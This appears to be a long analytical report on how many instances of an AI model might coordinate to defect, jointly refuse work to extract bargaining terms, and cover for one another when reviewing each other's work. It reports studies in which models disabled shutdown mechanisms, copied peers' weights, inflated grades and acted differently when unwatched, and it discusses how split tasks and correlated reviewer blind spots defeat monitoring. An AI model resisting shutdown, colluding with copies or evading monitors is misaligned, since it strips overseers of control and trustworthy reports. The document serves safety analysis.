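Instances that share what they learn can succeed where the same number working separately would fail. Suppose an attack requires three pieces of information, and one instance has a 27 percent chance of finding each. Alone, it finds all three about 2 percent of the time (0.27³). If five instances search without communicating, the chance that at least one finds all three is about 10 percent. If they pool their findings, the chance that somebody finds a given piece is 1 − 0.73⁵, or 79 percent, and the chance that the group has all three is 50 percent. This assumes that the instances search independently. If they all look in the same places and find the same things, the chance stays at 2 percent even with pooling.

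Anthropic tested a version of this by asking 45 agents to find vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects. The agents started with the same prompt, and each had its own virtual machine and access to a shared forum. They reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which were new and valid. For comparison, other agents each searched an assigned part of the code without communicating with the rest.

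A coordinating group of agents running on Claude Mythos Preview found 266 vulnerabilities using 27 million tokens, while separate agents running on the same model found 21 using 6.5 million. That is about ten per million tokens for the group and about three for the separate agents. The group also kept finding new vulnerabilities at a roughly constant rate. A group running on the weaker model Opus 4.8 found 41.

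These totals overstate the benefit of working together. The separate agents had instructions to look in each project's core directories, while the group could search anywhere, and about half of its findings were outside those directories. Within them, Anthropic judged that the two methods used a comparable number of tokens per flaw found. The experiment did not test 45 agents searching anywhere without a forum, so the extra findings might come from the freedom to choose easier code, communication, or both.

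The group found 254 flaws that the separate agents missed, but it missed 9 of the 21 that they found. Members of the group also built their own tools and came to specialize in particular kinds of flaw. Anthropic predicts that this sort of coordination will eventually outperform uncoordinated search, although the result in the core code does not yet show it.

Searching for flaws is also easy to divide, because each discovery counts separately and an agent that misses a flaw does not undermine the others' work. An attack, however, may need several weaknesses that work in combination, so Anderson argues that real attacks benefit more from coordination than the parity in the core code suggests. An instance that has found one kind of weakness can tell another to look for the same kind in its own part of the system. Such a prompt might matter a good deal, because language models rarely connect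 findings from different fields unprompted, even when they can follow the connection once it is pointed out. Agents in the July 2026 OpenAI incident used exploits that other agents had shared. A group can also do more before the defenders respond. If ten instances can divide 20 hours of work evenly, they finish in two, and a monitor that reviews activity every four hours may not detect any of it until they are done.

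Instances can pool information only if they share what they have and take seriously what others share. Anthropic tested this with *hidden profile* tasks, borrowed from research on human groups. Four agents discussed two options, such as two candidates for a job, and then voted. The facts given to all four favored the wrong option, while the facts given to only one agent each favored the right one. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. Groups running on Mythos 5 were right in about 85 percent of 400 episodes, but groups running on the other models were right in only 17 to 36 percent, which is worse than guessing at random. The agents kept decisive facts to themselves or gave way once the others seemed to agree.

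In the attack that requires three pieces of information, a group that behaved like most of these models might have all three and still fail. The large gap between Mythos 5 and the other models suggests that this obstacle is temporary and that an estimate based on an older model would not reflect the change.

### Tasks that need several positions at once

Some tasks are impossible for a single instance, however capable, because they require access or action in more than one place. One instance may be able to change a piece of code but lack permission to approve the change. Another may need a second instance to keep a backup running in a different data center while it acts in its own. An instance tested alone on such a task has a success rate of zero, and repeated attempts by separate instances don't raise it. For 50 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − 0)^50, which is still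 zero. The coalition value can still be large, as with the three voters.

Suppose a plan has five roles, each of which only one particular instance is in a position to fill, and each instance takes part with probability 0.9. If they decide independently, the probability that all five take part is 0.9⁵, or 59 percent. If they are so alike that they all make the same decision, it is 90 percent. The less likely each instance is to take part, the larger the ratio of the second probability to the first.

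This is the reverse of what happens with repeated attempts, where similarity among instances lowers the group's chance of success. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proves that both effects arise when attempts share conditions that make success more or less likely for all of them. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds is then no higher than if the attempts were independent, and the chance that all succeed is no lower. Good conditions produce many successes together, which helps when the group needs every attempt to succeed, but the extra successes are wasted when it needs only one.

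Tests of ordinary work show how large the effect can be. *FinancialAuditBench* (Huang, Babu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 45 auditing tasks, with eight attempts per task, and passed an attempt only if it met every criterion. The best model passed 69 percent of its attempts. If every attempt had independently had a 69 percent chance of passing, the model would have passed all eight attempts on about 5 percent of the tasks, but it did so on 44 percent. Success would be less correlated across five different roles than across repeated attempts at the same task, because a model might perform four of the roles reliably and always fail at the fifth.

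Deciding alike is also less of an advantage if instances can replace one another. If each instance has a 90 percent chance of taking part, instances that all decide alike fill five interchangeable roles 90 percent of the time. With six independent instances, at least five take part 89 percent of the time, and with seven, this rises to 97 percent. A deployment of thousands has plenty of spare instances for any role that an ordinary instance can fill. The decisions of particular instances matter most for rare positions, such as the few with access to the monitoring system.

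Instances also have to take on different roles, which copies of some smaller models failed to do in games run by Sinishaw and colleagues. The agents in Anthropic's experiments had a similar problem even when they could talk. When the researchers asked a group to work together and have each member create something impressive, over half the agents chose one of the same two kinds of program, and those with similar projects ran into similar failures. Instances of a deployed model may avoid this more easily than a group that starts from one prompt, because they already have different tasks and permissions, which can determine who does what.

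Splitting a task can also make it harder to recognize. Anderson describes a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which a hacking group used Claude to divide the work into subtasks and had other Claude agents carry them out. Monitoring failed because each subtask looked harmless on its own. Splitting a task this way raises *p* in the formula even if no instance becomes more capable. Humans directed the campaign, however, so it does not show whether instances would divide a task on their own initiative.

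### The costs of coordination

Groups lose some of these gains to coordination, and they lose more when members depend on one another. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game for the web. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and all shared a forum and a code repository. The researchers counted the pull requests (proposed changes to the shared code) that the agents merged, and measured how much agents worked on files that others had mostly written.

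The share of pull requests that were merged fell as groups grew, most steeply for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. In groups of 80, they opened 876 and 980 pull requests and merged few of them, often because two changes conflicted and the agents abandoned both. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, but largely because their agents avoided one another's files. Only Sonnet 5 both shared code and merged most of its changes. Telling the agents which teams to form, or making one of them the chief executive, made little difference. All the games were bad, with baffling interfaces and speeds unsuited to human players. Models that avoid conflict by working separately could still make many attempts in parallel, but they would struggle with a plan whose parts have to fit together.

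*CooperBench* (2026) compared pairs of agents, in which each agent had to add one feature to a program, with a single agent that had to add both. The pairs succeeded less often than the single agent with every model tested. On the tasks used to test larger groups, success fell from 68.6 percent with two agents to 46.5 percent with three and 30 percent with four. The gap between pairs and the single agent was widest on tasks of medium difficulty, because easy tasks left the pairs with effort to spare for coordinating and the single agent also did poorly on the hardest tasks.

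Whether a team helps depends heavily on the task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, with the same tools and total computing budget. On financial analysis, a team under a central coordinator raised the average score from 0.35 to 0.63, a gain of 81 percent. This work is easy to divide, since one agent can read company filings while another follows the news. On a planning task set in the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, the worst by 70 percent. One team assigned an agent to look up a recipe and another to check the inventory, although a single agent could complete the whole task in three steps.

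Teams did 0.3 percent worse than single agents on average across all six sets of tasks, and between 2 and 15 percent worse on software engineering problems. They also used between 58 and 515 percent more tokens, depending on how they communicated. Kim and colleagues found that adding agents tended to hurt performance once a single agent could solve about 45 percent of the tasks. An attempt at defection that succeeds 2 percent of the time is far below that level, so a team could help if the work can be divided. However, their statistical model explains only about 37 percent of the variation in performance, so it is a weak basis for predicting what a team would gain on an unfamiliar task.

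*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect losses when agents work together. An agent must compress its findings into a message to report them to another agent, and the recipient cannot recover what the message leaves out. In tests with three families of models, single agents matched or beat teams on questions that require several linked steps of reasoning when both were allowed the same amount of thinking.

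Comparing a group with a single instance on equal token budgets is less suitable for estimating a defection payoff than for deciding how to spend a fixed amount of computing power. Fifty deployed instances already have fifty budgets, which their developer assigned to them for other work. The group only has to achieve more with fifty budgets than one instance can with one, even if it uses the tokens less efficiently. It could waste most of its effort and still do so on tasks that divide easily, but extra budgets may add little beyond repeated attempts when every step depends on the last.

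The models in these comparisons are also older than those now in use. The strongest models Kim and colleagues tested were from the generation of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the game-building and hidden-profile experiments, newer models mostly coordinated better than older ones, so current models would probably lose less by coordinating than the models in these comparisons did.

### How many copies can run

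Computing power limits the size of a group. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how much text the world's Blackwell chips, Nvidia's leading generation at the end of 2025, could produce with a model similar to Kimi K2.6, which has about a trillion parameters. The chips could produce 20 billion tokens a second if each request had 8,000 tokens of input, but only 500 million if each had 128,000, which is more typical of long agentic work. Epoch assumes that each user receives at least 35 tokens a second, so the lower figure corresponds to about 14 million instances running at once.

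No developer controls all of these chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts OpenAI's share of the world's working AI computing power at 10 to 15 percent at the end of 2025. That share of the 14 million is 1.4 to 2.1 million instances with long contexts. Two corrections to this estimate nearly cancel out. Blackwell chips made up only about 40 percent of the world's supply, which raises the estimate. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI used only about half its computing power to run models for its users, which lowers it. Epoch AI expects capacity to grow 3.4-fold a year, which would allow several million instances by the end of 2026. Using a larger model, or running one faster, would allow fewer.

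Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* had earlier reached a similar estimate by a different method. It divided the roughly 19 trillion tokens that GPT-5 processed each day by the number needed to match a human's daily work. This gave about 7 million digital workers, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The estimate measures the amount of work done, not the number of copies running at once, and the wide interval shows that the exact limit is very uncertain.

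A defecting group usually faces a lower limit on its size. Instances that act together while doing their assigned jobs use capacity they already have, so their number depends on how many the developer deploys. To start more copies, they would need hardware that nobody is using or that nobody would miss. Epoch AI found that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, much faster than supply, so developers will probably leave little hardware idle.

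A group that escaped with the model's weights would need its own hardware, but not much. Dividing 500 million tokens a second among the roughly 48,000 racks of Blackwell chips in Epoch's calculation gives about 10,400 tokens a second per rack, enough to run some 300 instances with long contexts. The fifty instances in the example would need only a fraction of one rack.

For most plans, the similarity of the instances will therefore limit the group more than hardware will. If there is an 80 percent chance that all attempts succeed or fail together, fifty copies succeed 14 percent of the time, and a million would succeed just under 22 percent.

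## How joint refusal changes the developer's fallback

A group of instances can also improve its bargaining terms without attacking anything, by jointly refusing to work. The threat point is what the developer and the model each get if talks fail, and a joint refusal can lower what the developer gets.

### What the developer has left

Write *W* for the value of the model's work to the developer, *D* for what the developer gets without an agreement and *A* for what the AI side gets without one. Nash's solution gives each side its fallback plus half of what agreement adds, so:

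AI side's share = (*W* − *D* + *A*) / 2

Suppose the model's total output is worth 100 and the AI side gets nothing without an agreement. As Transformer points out, chatbots already do ordinary work for nothing extra. If they keep working during a deadlock, the developer's fallback is the full 100 and the AI side's share is zero.

One refusing instance barely changes the developer's fallback. The developer closes it and starts another copy, and if the developer loses 0.02 from the interruption, the instance can bargain for only 0.01. But if every instance refuses, including newly started ones, and the developer has nothing else to run, its fallback drops to zero and each side gets 50. Joint refusal has this effect without changing the chance that an attack would succeed.

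Developers usually have another model they can run. If an older or retrained model still yields 80, agreement adds only 20, and the AI side gets half of that, 10. This assumes that the developer can use the replacement while talks continue. If using it means giving up the refusing model for good, the replacement is an outside option, which affects the deal only if it is worth more than the 50 the developer would get without it.

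| Value of the replacement | AI side's share if the developer can use it during talks | AI side's share if using it ends the talks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 40 | 30 | 50 |
| 80 | 10 | 20 |
| 95 | 2.5 | 5 |

The middle column probably fits an older model better, since a developer can send requests to it and switch back later.

Refusing can also worsen the AI side's fallback. If the developer responds by retraining the model, and this is a loss of 10 to the model, its share when a replacement is worth 80 falls from 10 to 5. If the loss is 20, its share falls to zero. Refusal therefore improves the group's terms only if it lowers the developer's fallback by more than it lowers the group's.

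### Bargaining jointly or separately

Labor economists have worked out when workers gain by bargaining with an employer together. Horn and Wolinsky (1988), in *Worker Substitutability and Patterns of Unionisation*, modeled a firm and two groups of workers who decide beforehand whether to organize jointly or separately. The groups organize jointly if they are substitutes, meaning each can replace the other, and separately if they are complements, meaning each needs the other to be productive.

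*Product Market Competition and Trade Union Structure* (Beniers and Dur, 2003) compares joint and separate unions. A joint union can stop all production, so it bargains over the firm's whole output. A separate union bargains only over its members' marginal contribution, which is what the firm would lose if they alone stopped work. In both cases, the union gets half of what it bargains over.

Suppose two groups of instances produce 100 together, either could produce 80 alone, and a group that bargains with the developer gets half of what it can withhold. If the groups bargain separately, each can withhold only 20 and gets 10, for a total of 20. If they bargain jointly, they can withhold all 100 and get 50. Joint bargaining is worse for them if one group writes code, the other tests it, and nothing can ship without both. Each group can then withhold the full 100 on its own and gets 50, which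 leaves the developer with nothing, whereas joint bargaining would get the two groups only 50 in total. In general, if either group alone can produce *x*, separate bargaining gets them 100 − *x* in total, so joint bargaining is better for them when *x* is above 50.

Copies doing the same job fit the first case, and copies in specialized roles may fit the second. But specialized copies fit it less well than human specialists would, because the developer can move a copy from writing code to testing. Their roles are complementary only if an instance has something that a fresh copy lacks, such as weeks of accumulated context or access that takes time to grant.

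Beniers and Dur show that a firm with little competition can recover some of its losses from a partial strike by raising prices, but it has nothing to sell when everyone strikes. Demand for tokens has been growing much faster than supply, so a developer facing a partial refusal could probably charge more for its remaining capacity. This makes a complete refusal more valuable to the instances relative to a partial one.

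The case for joint bargaining is weaker if the number of workers is also negotiated. Upmann and Müller (2013), in *The Structure of Firm-Specific Labour Unions*, found that in this case at least one group, and sometimes both, would do worse in a joint union than in separate ones, even if the groups are not complements. One reason is that a joint union accounts for how one group's demands reduce what the firm can offer the other, so it asks for less. Terms offered to a model might well cover how many instances run, especially if the model wants computing power.

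### Bargaining one at a time

A developer might prefer to approach instances individually. *Intra-firm Bargaining under Non-binding Contracts* (Stole and Zwiebel, 1996) models a firm that bargains with its employees when neither side can commit to future wages. If one worker leaves, the firm has to renegotiate with the others, who are now harder to do without. A worker can therefore get more than half of their marginal contribution.

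In the example where either group alone produces 80, a developer that lost one group would split the 80 with the other and keep 40. With both groups the total is 100, which is 60 more than the developer's 40. The three parties divide that 60 equally, so each group gets 20 and the developer gets 40 plus 20, or 60. Each party's share is its Shapley value, which is the average amount it adds over every order in which the parties could join.

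*Intra Firm Bargaining and Shapley Values* (Brügemann, Gautier and Menzio, 2018) corrected one of Stole and Zwiebel's theorems. In Stole and Zwiebel's procedure, the firm bargains with each worker in turn, and those earlier in the queue get more. A raise for the first worker costs the firm less than its full amount, because it lowers what later workers can get. In the example, the first group would get 30, the second 15 and the developer 55. The equal division returns if a worker who rejects an offer goes to the back of the queue. It can also return if workers cannot observe one another's negotiations, which a developer could easily arrange for separate instances.

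The table gives the two groups' combined share of an output of 100:

| Output of one group alone | Separate unions | One at a time, with gains divided equally | Joint union |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20 | 40 | 50 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 0 | 100 | 67 | 50 |

Brügemann and colleagues assume that each additional worker adds less than the one before, so the last row extends the equal division beyond the case they study.

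All of these figures hold only if the developer cannot replace a group that leaves. *A Theory of the Firm with Non-binding Employment Contracts* (Wolinsky, 2000) models a firm that can replace workers who quit, but only with time and effort, so the workers keep some bargaining power. A developer can replace an ordinary instance almost immediately, so interchangeable instances that bargain separately would get close to nothing instead of 20 or 40. They would therefore gain far more from acting jointly than human workers do.

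### Harsanyi's joint-bargaining paradox

The bottom row of the table also illustrates a paradox that the economist John Harsanyi described in 1977, in which parties can get less by bargaining together. If production requires the consent of the developer and both groups, each of the three gets a third of the output. If the two groups merge, they get half between them, or a quarter each. Fifty instances that each had a veto would get 98 percent of the output by bargaining separately, but only 50 percent if they merged.

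Vidal-Puga (2005), in *The Harsanyi paradox and the "right to talk" in bargaining among coalitions*, discusses Suchan Chae and Paul Heidhues's explanation of the paradox that merging can weaken players' bargaining position. Players who merge give up several separate rights to make proposals in return for one, which strengthens the outsider. The paradox arises in pure bargaining, where there is nothing to share unless everyone agrees. Chae and Heidhues showed in *Nash bargaining solution with coalitions and the joint bargaining paradox* that merging can benefit players when smaller groups can achieve something without the rest.

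Vidal-Puga's example has three players, two of whom can merge. When those two could earn 2.5 together without the third player, merging raised each one's expected payoff from about 1.22 to 1.25. When problems with sharing information limited their joint earnings to 2, no more than they could earn in total separately, merging lowered it from about 1.135 to 1.125. Merging helped in both cases when the merged pair could make proposals as often as its two members would have separately.

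The paradox should seldom apply to copies of a model, because no copy has a veto if another can do its job. It might apply to a few instances that each control a necessary step and that the developer cannot quickly replace. Even then, it would apply only if the developer negotiated with each of them separately, and the developer could instead treat them as one party from the start.

A developer can lose from joint bargaining even if the instances gain nothing. In *Decentralized or Collective Bargaining in a Strategy Experiment*, two players could bargain with a third either separately or together. Theory predicted that they would bargain separately, but many bargained together. Doing so had no significant effect on their own payoffs but reduced the third player's.

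### Where the comparison with workers breaks down

A developer whose AI instances jointly refuse to work can try to change what they want by retraining them, an option an employer doesn't have with strikers. Salib and Goldstein explain that under current law, any contract with an AI is at best unenforceable. An AI system also has no recognized right to withhold its work. A group of instances that won better terms by refusing would therefore have only the developer's promise to rely on.

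Retraining limits how long a refusal lasts, so the developer's fallback depends heavily on how reliably retraining works. Suppose a model would produce its 100 units of value over 50 weeks, retraining takes two weeks, and an older model does 80 percent of the work in the meantime. If retraining works, the developer loses only 0.8 units, leaving aside the cost of retraining, and the AI side could bargain for half of that, 0.4. If there is an even chance that retraining fails and the developer has to use the older model for all 50 weeks, the expected loss rises to 10.4 units and the AI side's share to 5.2.

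A developer facing a joint refusal may not need to retrain. Bayesian Investor's *Should you honor an AI's picket line* (2026) argues that the simplest AI strikes would fail because the company would restore the system from backups. The strikers would have to get the restored copies to join them or rely mainly on human help. The post adds that current instances can hardly organize a strike because their goals may not persist for long and they have no obvious channel that many other instances would read.

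These obstacles matter less if the refusal comes from the weights. A restart erases whatever an instance picked up from its conversation, but a fresh copy with the same weights would refuse for the same reason, without receiving any message. The similarity between copies, which makes their repeated attacks less useful, would therefore make their refusal harder to break. The developer would have to retrain the model or go back to earlier weights.

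Refusing also requires less of a model than attacking does. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study of how to halt AI systems, explains that a model's output becomes an action only through the program that runs it. To attack, a model needs that program to carry out its output, but it can refuse by producing nothing useful. A developer who controls the program can still connect a different model to it.

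Unlike human strikers, an unpaid model loses no wages while it waits, but it cannot hold out for long either if it expects its developer to replace it within a year. Its position would be strongest if no older model could do its work. Redwood Research guesses that a misaligned AI's prospects improve drastically once it can fully automate AI research. A developer that depended on such a model for its research might have a fallback well below 80.

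The even split is also an assumption. DiGiovanni lists pay for AI labor among the things AIs might bargain over, but warns against assuming that the parties will settle on a standard bargaining solution. If the developer committed to keeping at least 95 and the group to getting at least 10, they would reach no deal, even though one could have left both better off than their fallbacks.

### Whether instances have refused together

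Nobody appears to have documented a case of a model's instances jointly withholding work from their developer. Individual models do refuse tasks, and a model trained to decline a certain kind of request tends to decline it in every instance. Such refusals can be widespread without anyone organizing them, but developers train for them, and the models are not using them to get better terms.

Models have at least talked about collective action. In *Does overwork make agents Marxist?*, the economist Alex Imas describes 3,680 sessions in which researchers told a model it was one worker on a four-person team summarizing technical documents. According to The Indian Express' *The AI agent is learning workers' rights*, one agent wrote that "tech workers need collective bargaining rights".

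*Minty's Week in AI* (Minty, 2026) reports that repetitive work with arbitrary rejections lowered AI models' stated faith in the system by 2 to 5 percent on a seven-point scale, while pay and management style had little effect. The study measured attitudes, not joint refusals. If the change came only from the conversation, restarting the model would remove it.

Agents have also acted for one another's benefit. i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026) reports that the research organization METR documented cases in which some agents gave up their own chance of completing a task to help their group. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that researchers at two University of California campuses found models using deception and sabotage to prevent other models from being shut down. Such behavior could matter most where a company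 has one agent supervise another's work.

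## When instances review and cover for one another

Developers run too many instances for people to check all their work, so they often have one instance review what another has done. If the reviewer lets misconduct through, defection becomes more likely to succeed.

One instance covers for another when it approves, excuses or keeps silent about the other's misconduct. This has three possible causes, which look the same from outside. The reviewer may recognize the misconduct and protect the other instance on purpose. It may judge the work too leniently because the work resembles its own. Or it may miss the fault because copies overlook the same things. Only deliberate protection is collusion, meaning cooperation that the instances' developer did not approve and would not want.

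All three raise *p*, the chance that defection succeeds. Suppose that an attempt in the running example succeeds 20 percent of the time if nobody reports it and always fails if somebody does. If the reviewer misses 10 percent of attempts, *p* is 0.2 × 0.1, or 2 percent, as before. If the reviewer also deliberately covers for a share *c* of attempts, it lets through *c* + (1 − *c*) × 0.1 of them. When *c* reaches one sixth, the reviewer lets through 25 percent of attempts, *p* rises to 5 percent, and the developer's offer of 5 is no longer enough. When *c* reaches about 44 percent, *p* is about 10 percent and no division of the surplus will keep the model from defecting.

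The reason instances cover for one another still matters for predicting how often they will. A blind spot should show up in ordinary tests of a reviewer, whatever the stakes, but deliberate protection may appear only when the reviewer knows that its report would harm the other instance. A test without consequences could therefore miss it.

### Tirole's model of the bribed supervisor

Economists have studied deliberate cover since 1986, when Jean Tirole modeled an organization with an owner, a supervisor and a worker. The owner cannot see how productive the worker is. The supervisor sometimes finds evidence of it and can hide that evidence but not forge it. A productive worker who passes for an unproductive one can earn the same pay with less effort, so the worker may offer the supervisor a bribe to report finding nothing.

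Suppose that hiding the evidence is worth 10 to the worker, and that a secret payment loses 40 percent of its value on the way to the supervisor. The largest bribe the supervisor can receive is then worth 6. The owner can prevent the bribe by paying the supervisor at least 6 for producing the evidence, or can reduce the reward needed by making less of the worker's pay depend on the supervisor's report. If hiding the evidence is then worth only 4 to the worker, a reward of 2.4 is enough, but the worker has less reason to work hard and the owner loses some output.

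The cost of arranging a bribe therefore protects the owner. In *A theory of supervision with endogenous transaction costs*, Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort derive this cost from their model instead of assuming it, and find that it depends on the stakes and the accuracy of the supervision.

A worker might also pay the supervisor to stop looking. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) adds this kind of bribe to Tirole's model and shows that the owner can ignore it if supervision is likely to produce information at low cost. An AI reviewer can read another instance's work at little cost, so false reports are probably a larger concern for a developer than reviewers who stop looking.

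### What could serve as a bribe between copies

An instance has no money of its own to bribe a reviewer with, but it could offer computing time or help with a task on which the reviewer will be graded. Two instances could also agree to approve each other's work, but they would have to meet again and recognize each other, which an instance that exists for a single review cannot do. A promise to reward the reviewer after a successful defection would be hard to enforce. If each instance wants something for itself, bribery is probably harder for instances than for Tirole's worker and supervisor.

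If the instances share an aim, they don't need to bribe each other. In the example, a reviewer that discovers an attempt can report it, which reduces the attempt's chance of success to zero, or keep silent, which leaves the chance at 20 percent. Success is worth 100 to the reviewer too, so silence is worth 20. The developer would have to pay the reviewer more than 20 for an honest report, which is over four times what it offers the model for cooperating. The two instances don't need to exchange hidden messages or payments, so the developer loses the protection that transaction costs give Tirole's owner.

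Relying less on any one report can still help. If a second reviewer would independently report the attempt 90 percent of the time, the first reviewer's silence is worth only 0.2 × 0.1 × 100 = 2, and a reward of 5 is enough to make it report. But if the first reviewer expects the second to stay silent too, silence is worth 20 again. Copies with the same aim and information will probably make the same choice, so adding a second copy as reviewer may add little protection.

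### Whether models protect one another

Models sometimes protect other models without being offered anything in return. University of California researchers found this in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter and colleagues, 2026), where they tested eight models as agents at a fictional company. In some scenarios, the model had to grade another agent's work, which deserved a low grade, and company documents said that a low grade would lead to that agent's shutdown. In others, the model had to move or delete files on a server that held the other agent's weights. Nobody told the model to protect its peer, but it had access to a record of their past interactions.

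According to the supplement to the team's follow-up study, *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, the record summarized 47 rounds of trust games and gave the peer a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10. By default, the peer had the same model name as the agent being tested. To measure inflated grades, the researchers took the rate at which the model gave passing grades when the documents mentioned shutdown and subtracted the rate when they did not. Ordinary leniency and shared blind spots would affect both conditions, so the difference is evidence of deliberate protection.

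All eight models protected their peers in at least some scenarios. According to Fortune, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism for a trusted peer in 99.7 percent of trials, and Gemini 3 Pro copied a peer's weights to another server in up to 97 percent. Some models followed the rules unless they thought no humans were watching, in which case they protected the peer. Claude Haiku 4.5 instead refused openly and called the shutdown unethical, which doesn't count as cover because the developer learns about it. The models also protected peers with whom they had a bad history, though less often.

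Having a peer also changed how models treated their own shutdown. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in an average of 31 percent of trials with a peer and 1 percent without one. Testing a single instance would have revealed almost none of this resistance.

An independent replication, the LessWrong post *Peer preservation in LLMs*, tested five of the models and mostly confirmed that they protected trusted peers more. Its results for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original figures, but those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. Potter's team also got different results when they reran Gemini 3 Flash with the same setup, possibly because Google had changed the model. The 99.7 percent figure is therefore a poor guide to how that model behaves now.

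The replication also replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. The four models tested this way protected the human about as much as the AI. This counts against a special loyalty to other AIs and makes a shared plan to defect an unlikely explanation. Potter's team has suggested several other explanations, including role-playing, imitation of the training data and learning an overly broad idea of harm in safety training, but does not know which is right.

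At least some of the protection was deliberate and not the result of a blind spot. The replication used another model to classify the reasoning that Kimi K2.5 wrote before acting. In 99 percent of the runs where Kimi misbehaved, it had noticed that its action conflicted with its instructions and had given a reason for going ahead.

Greater capability had no consistent effect on peer protection. Within the Qwen3.5 family, larger models generally protected peers less, though the decline was uneven. More reasoning made Gemini 3 Flash protect peers more, but made Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.2 protect them less. In the small open model OLMo-3-7B, the total rate of peer protection stayed between 15 and 18 percent through three stages of training, but copying a peer's weights fell from 9.1 to 2.8 percent while behaving differently when unmonitored rose from 0.7 to 5 percent. A developer that tested only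 for weight copying would have seen the fall but missed the rise that partly offset it.

Two other studies suggest that agents protect one another in more than one team's scenarios. The Russian-language news site AOinform reports in *Искусственный интеллект выступил против отключения других ИИ-агентов* (2026) that researchers in Stuttgart and Oxford asked agents to supervise another system and shut it down if necessary. The agents tried to prevent the shutdown in 38.3 percent of cases.

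*Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) measured whether five models acted as though they cared about other models' welfare. Claude Opus 4.8 showed the most regard, and both it and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed more for instances of their own model family than for others. This preference could make copies more likely to cover for one another, although the researchers cannot tell whether concern for welfare caused the behavior. Opus 4.8 also showed more regard when it had to give up less to help. If instances are likewise less willing to cover for one another when they must give up more to do so, rewarding honest reports might reduce cover, as in Tirole's model.

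None of these results gives a value for *c* in the example. The peers in Potter's scenarios had performed badly or had their weights on a server that was about to be shut down, but they had not tried to defect. A model that inflates a weak peer's grade might still report sabotage, especially if its motive is a broad aversion to causing harm.

### Leniency toward one's own work

A reviewer can also approve misconduct without meaning to protect anyone. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, had ten models rate the same actions under different conditions. In one, a model rated code it had written earlier in the same conversation. In another, a user presented that code to the model for review in a new conversation. Since the code was identical, any difference in the ratings came from how the model encountered it.

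Models rated their work as safer and more correct when they had just produced it. In one test, researchers planted comments in a codebase that led models to write insecure code, and used only the cases where the models did so. Models were up to five times as likely to approve the insecure code when they reviewed it as their own earlier output. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 when it had just leaked the document. Shifts this large in the other direction were five to ten times rarer.

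The bias also made reviewers worse at telling correct code from faulty code, because it raised the ratings of faulty code more. Khullar and colleagues measured this ability as the chance that a reviewer rates a randomly chosen correct solution above a randomly chosen faulty one. The chance was 99 percent in a new conversation, 92 percent when the model rated its code in a later turn of the same conversation, and 89 percent when it wrote and rated the code in a single reply. Giving the model more room to reason did not consistently help.

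For a group of instances, the most important finding is that the bias depends more on the conversation than on the weights. Telling a model in a new conversation that it had written the code changed its average risk rating by no more than about half a point out of 10. A fresh copy reviewing another instance's work is in much the same position, so it should show little of this bias. The result is therefore only weak evidence that instances are lenient with one another, though it is strong evidence that an instance is lenient when reviewing itself.

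Models' preference for their own outputs could also carry over to copies. Khullar and colleagues cite earlier studies that found this preference, which apparently arises because models favor text they find predictable. A reviewer should find a copy's writing as predictable as its own, and one of the studies found that the preference extends to models from the same family. But these studies asked models to choose between outputs, and a strong model may prefer its own because they are better. The studies do not show that a model would excuse misconduct because it liked the writing.

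Khullar and colleagues point out that the failures they found resemble collusion even though the models were very unlikely to be scheming. A reviewer's approval of a copy's misconduct does not by itself prove that the two are working together.

### Blind spots that copies share

Adding a second reviewer helps only to the extent that it catches what the first one misses. If two reviewers each miss 10 percent of faults and their errors are independent, both miss 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 percent. If their errors are identical, both miss the same 10 percent and the second review is useless. For cases in between, let *m* be each reviewer's miss rate and *ρ* the correlation between their misses:

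chance that both miss = *m*² + *ρ* × *m*(1 − *m*)

The table applies this to the example and to a more dangerous attempt that would succeed 60 percent of the time if nobody reported it. The middle rows use error correlations from the study of small models estimating quantities, which found about 0.6 between different models and 0.9 between answers from the same model. Estimating quantities is a different kind of task, so these rows are only illustrations.

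| Correlation between misses | Both reviewers miss | *p* if unreported attempts succeed 20% of the time | *p* if they succeed 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| 0.6 | 6.4% | 1.3% | 3.8% |
| 0.9 | 9.1% | 1.8% | 5.5% |
| 1 | 10% | 2% | 6% |

With a single reviewer, the more dangerous attempt has a 6 percent chance of success, so the offer of 5 is too low. A second reviewer makes the offer sufficient if the correlation is 0.6, but not if it is 0.9. A developer that assumed independence would estimate *p* at 0.6 percent and wrongly conclude that it had a wide margin of safety.

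More copies may not help either. If a model can never recognize 8 percent of faults and misses a few others by chance, even a hundred copies will let through at least 8 percent.

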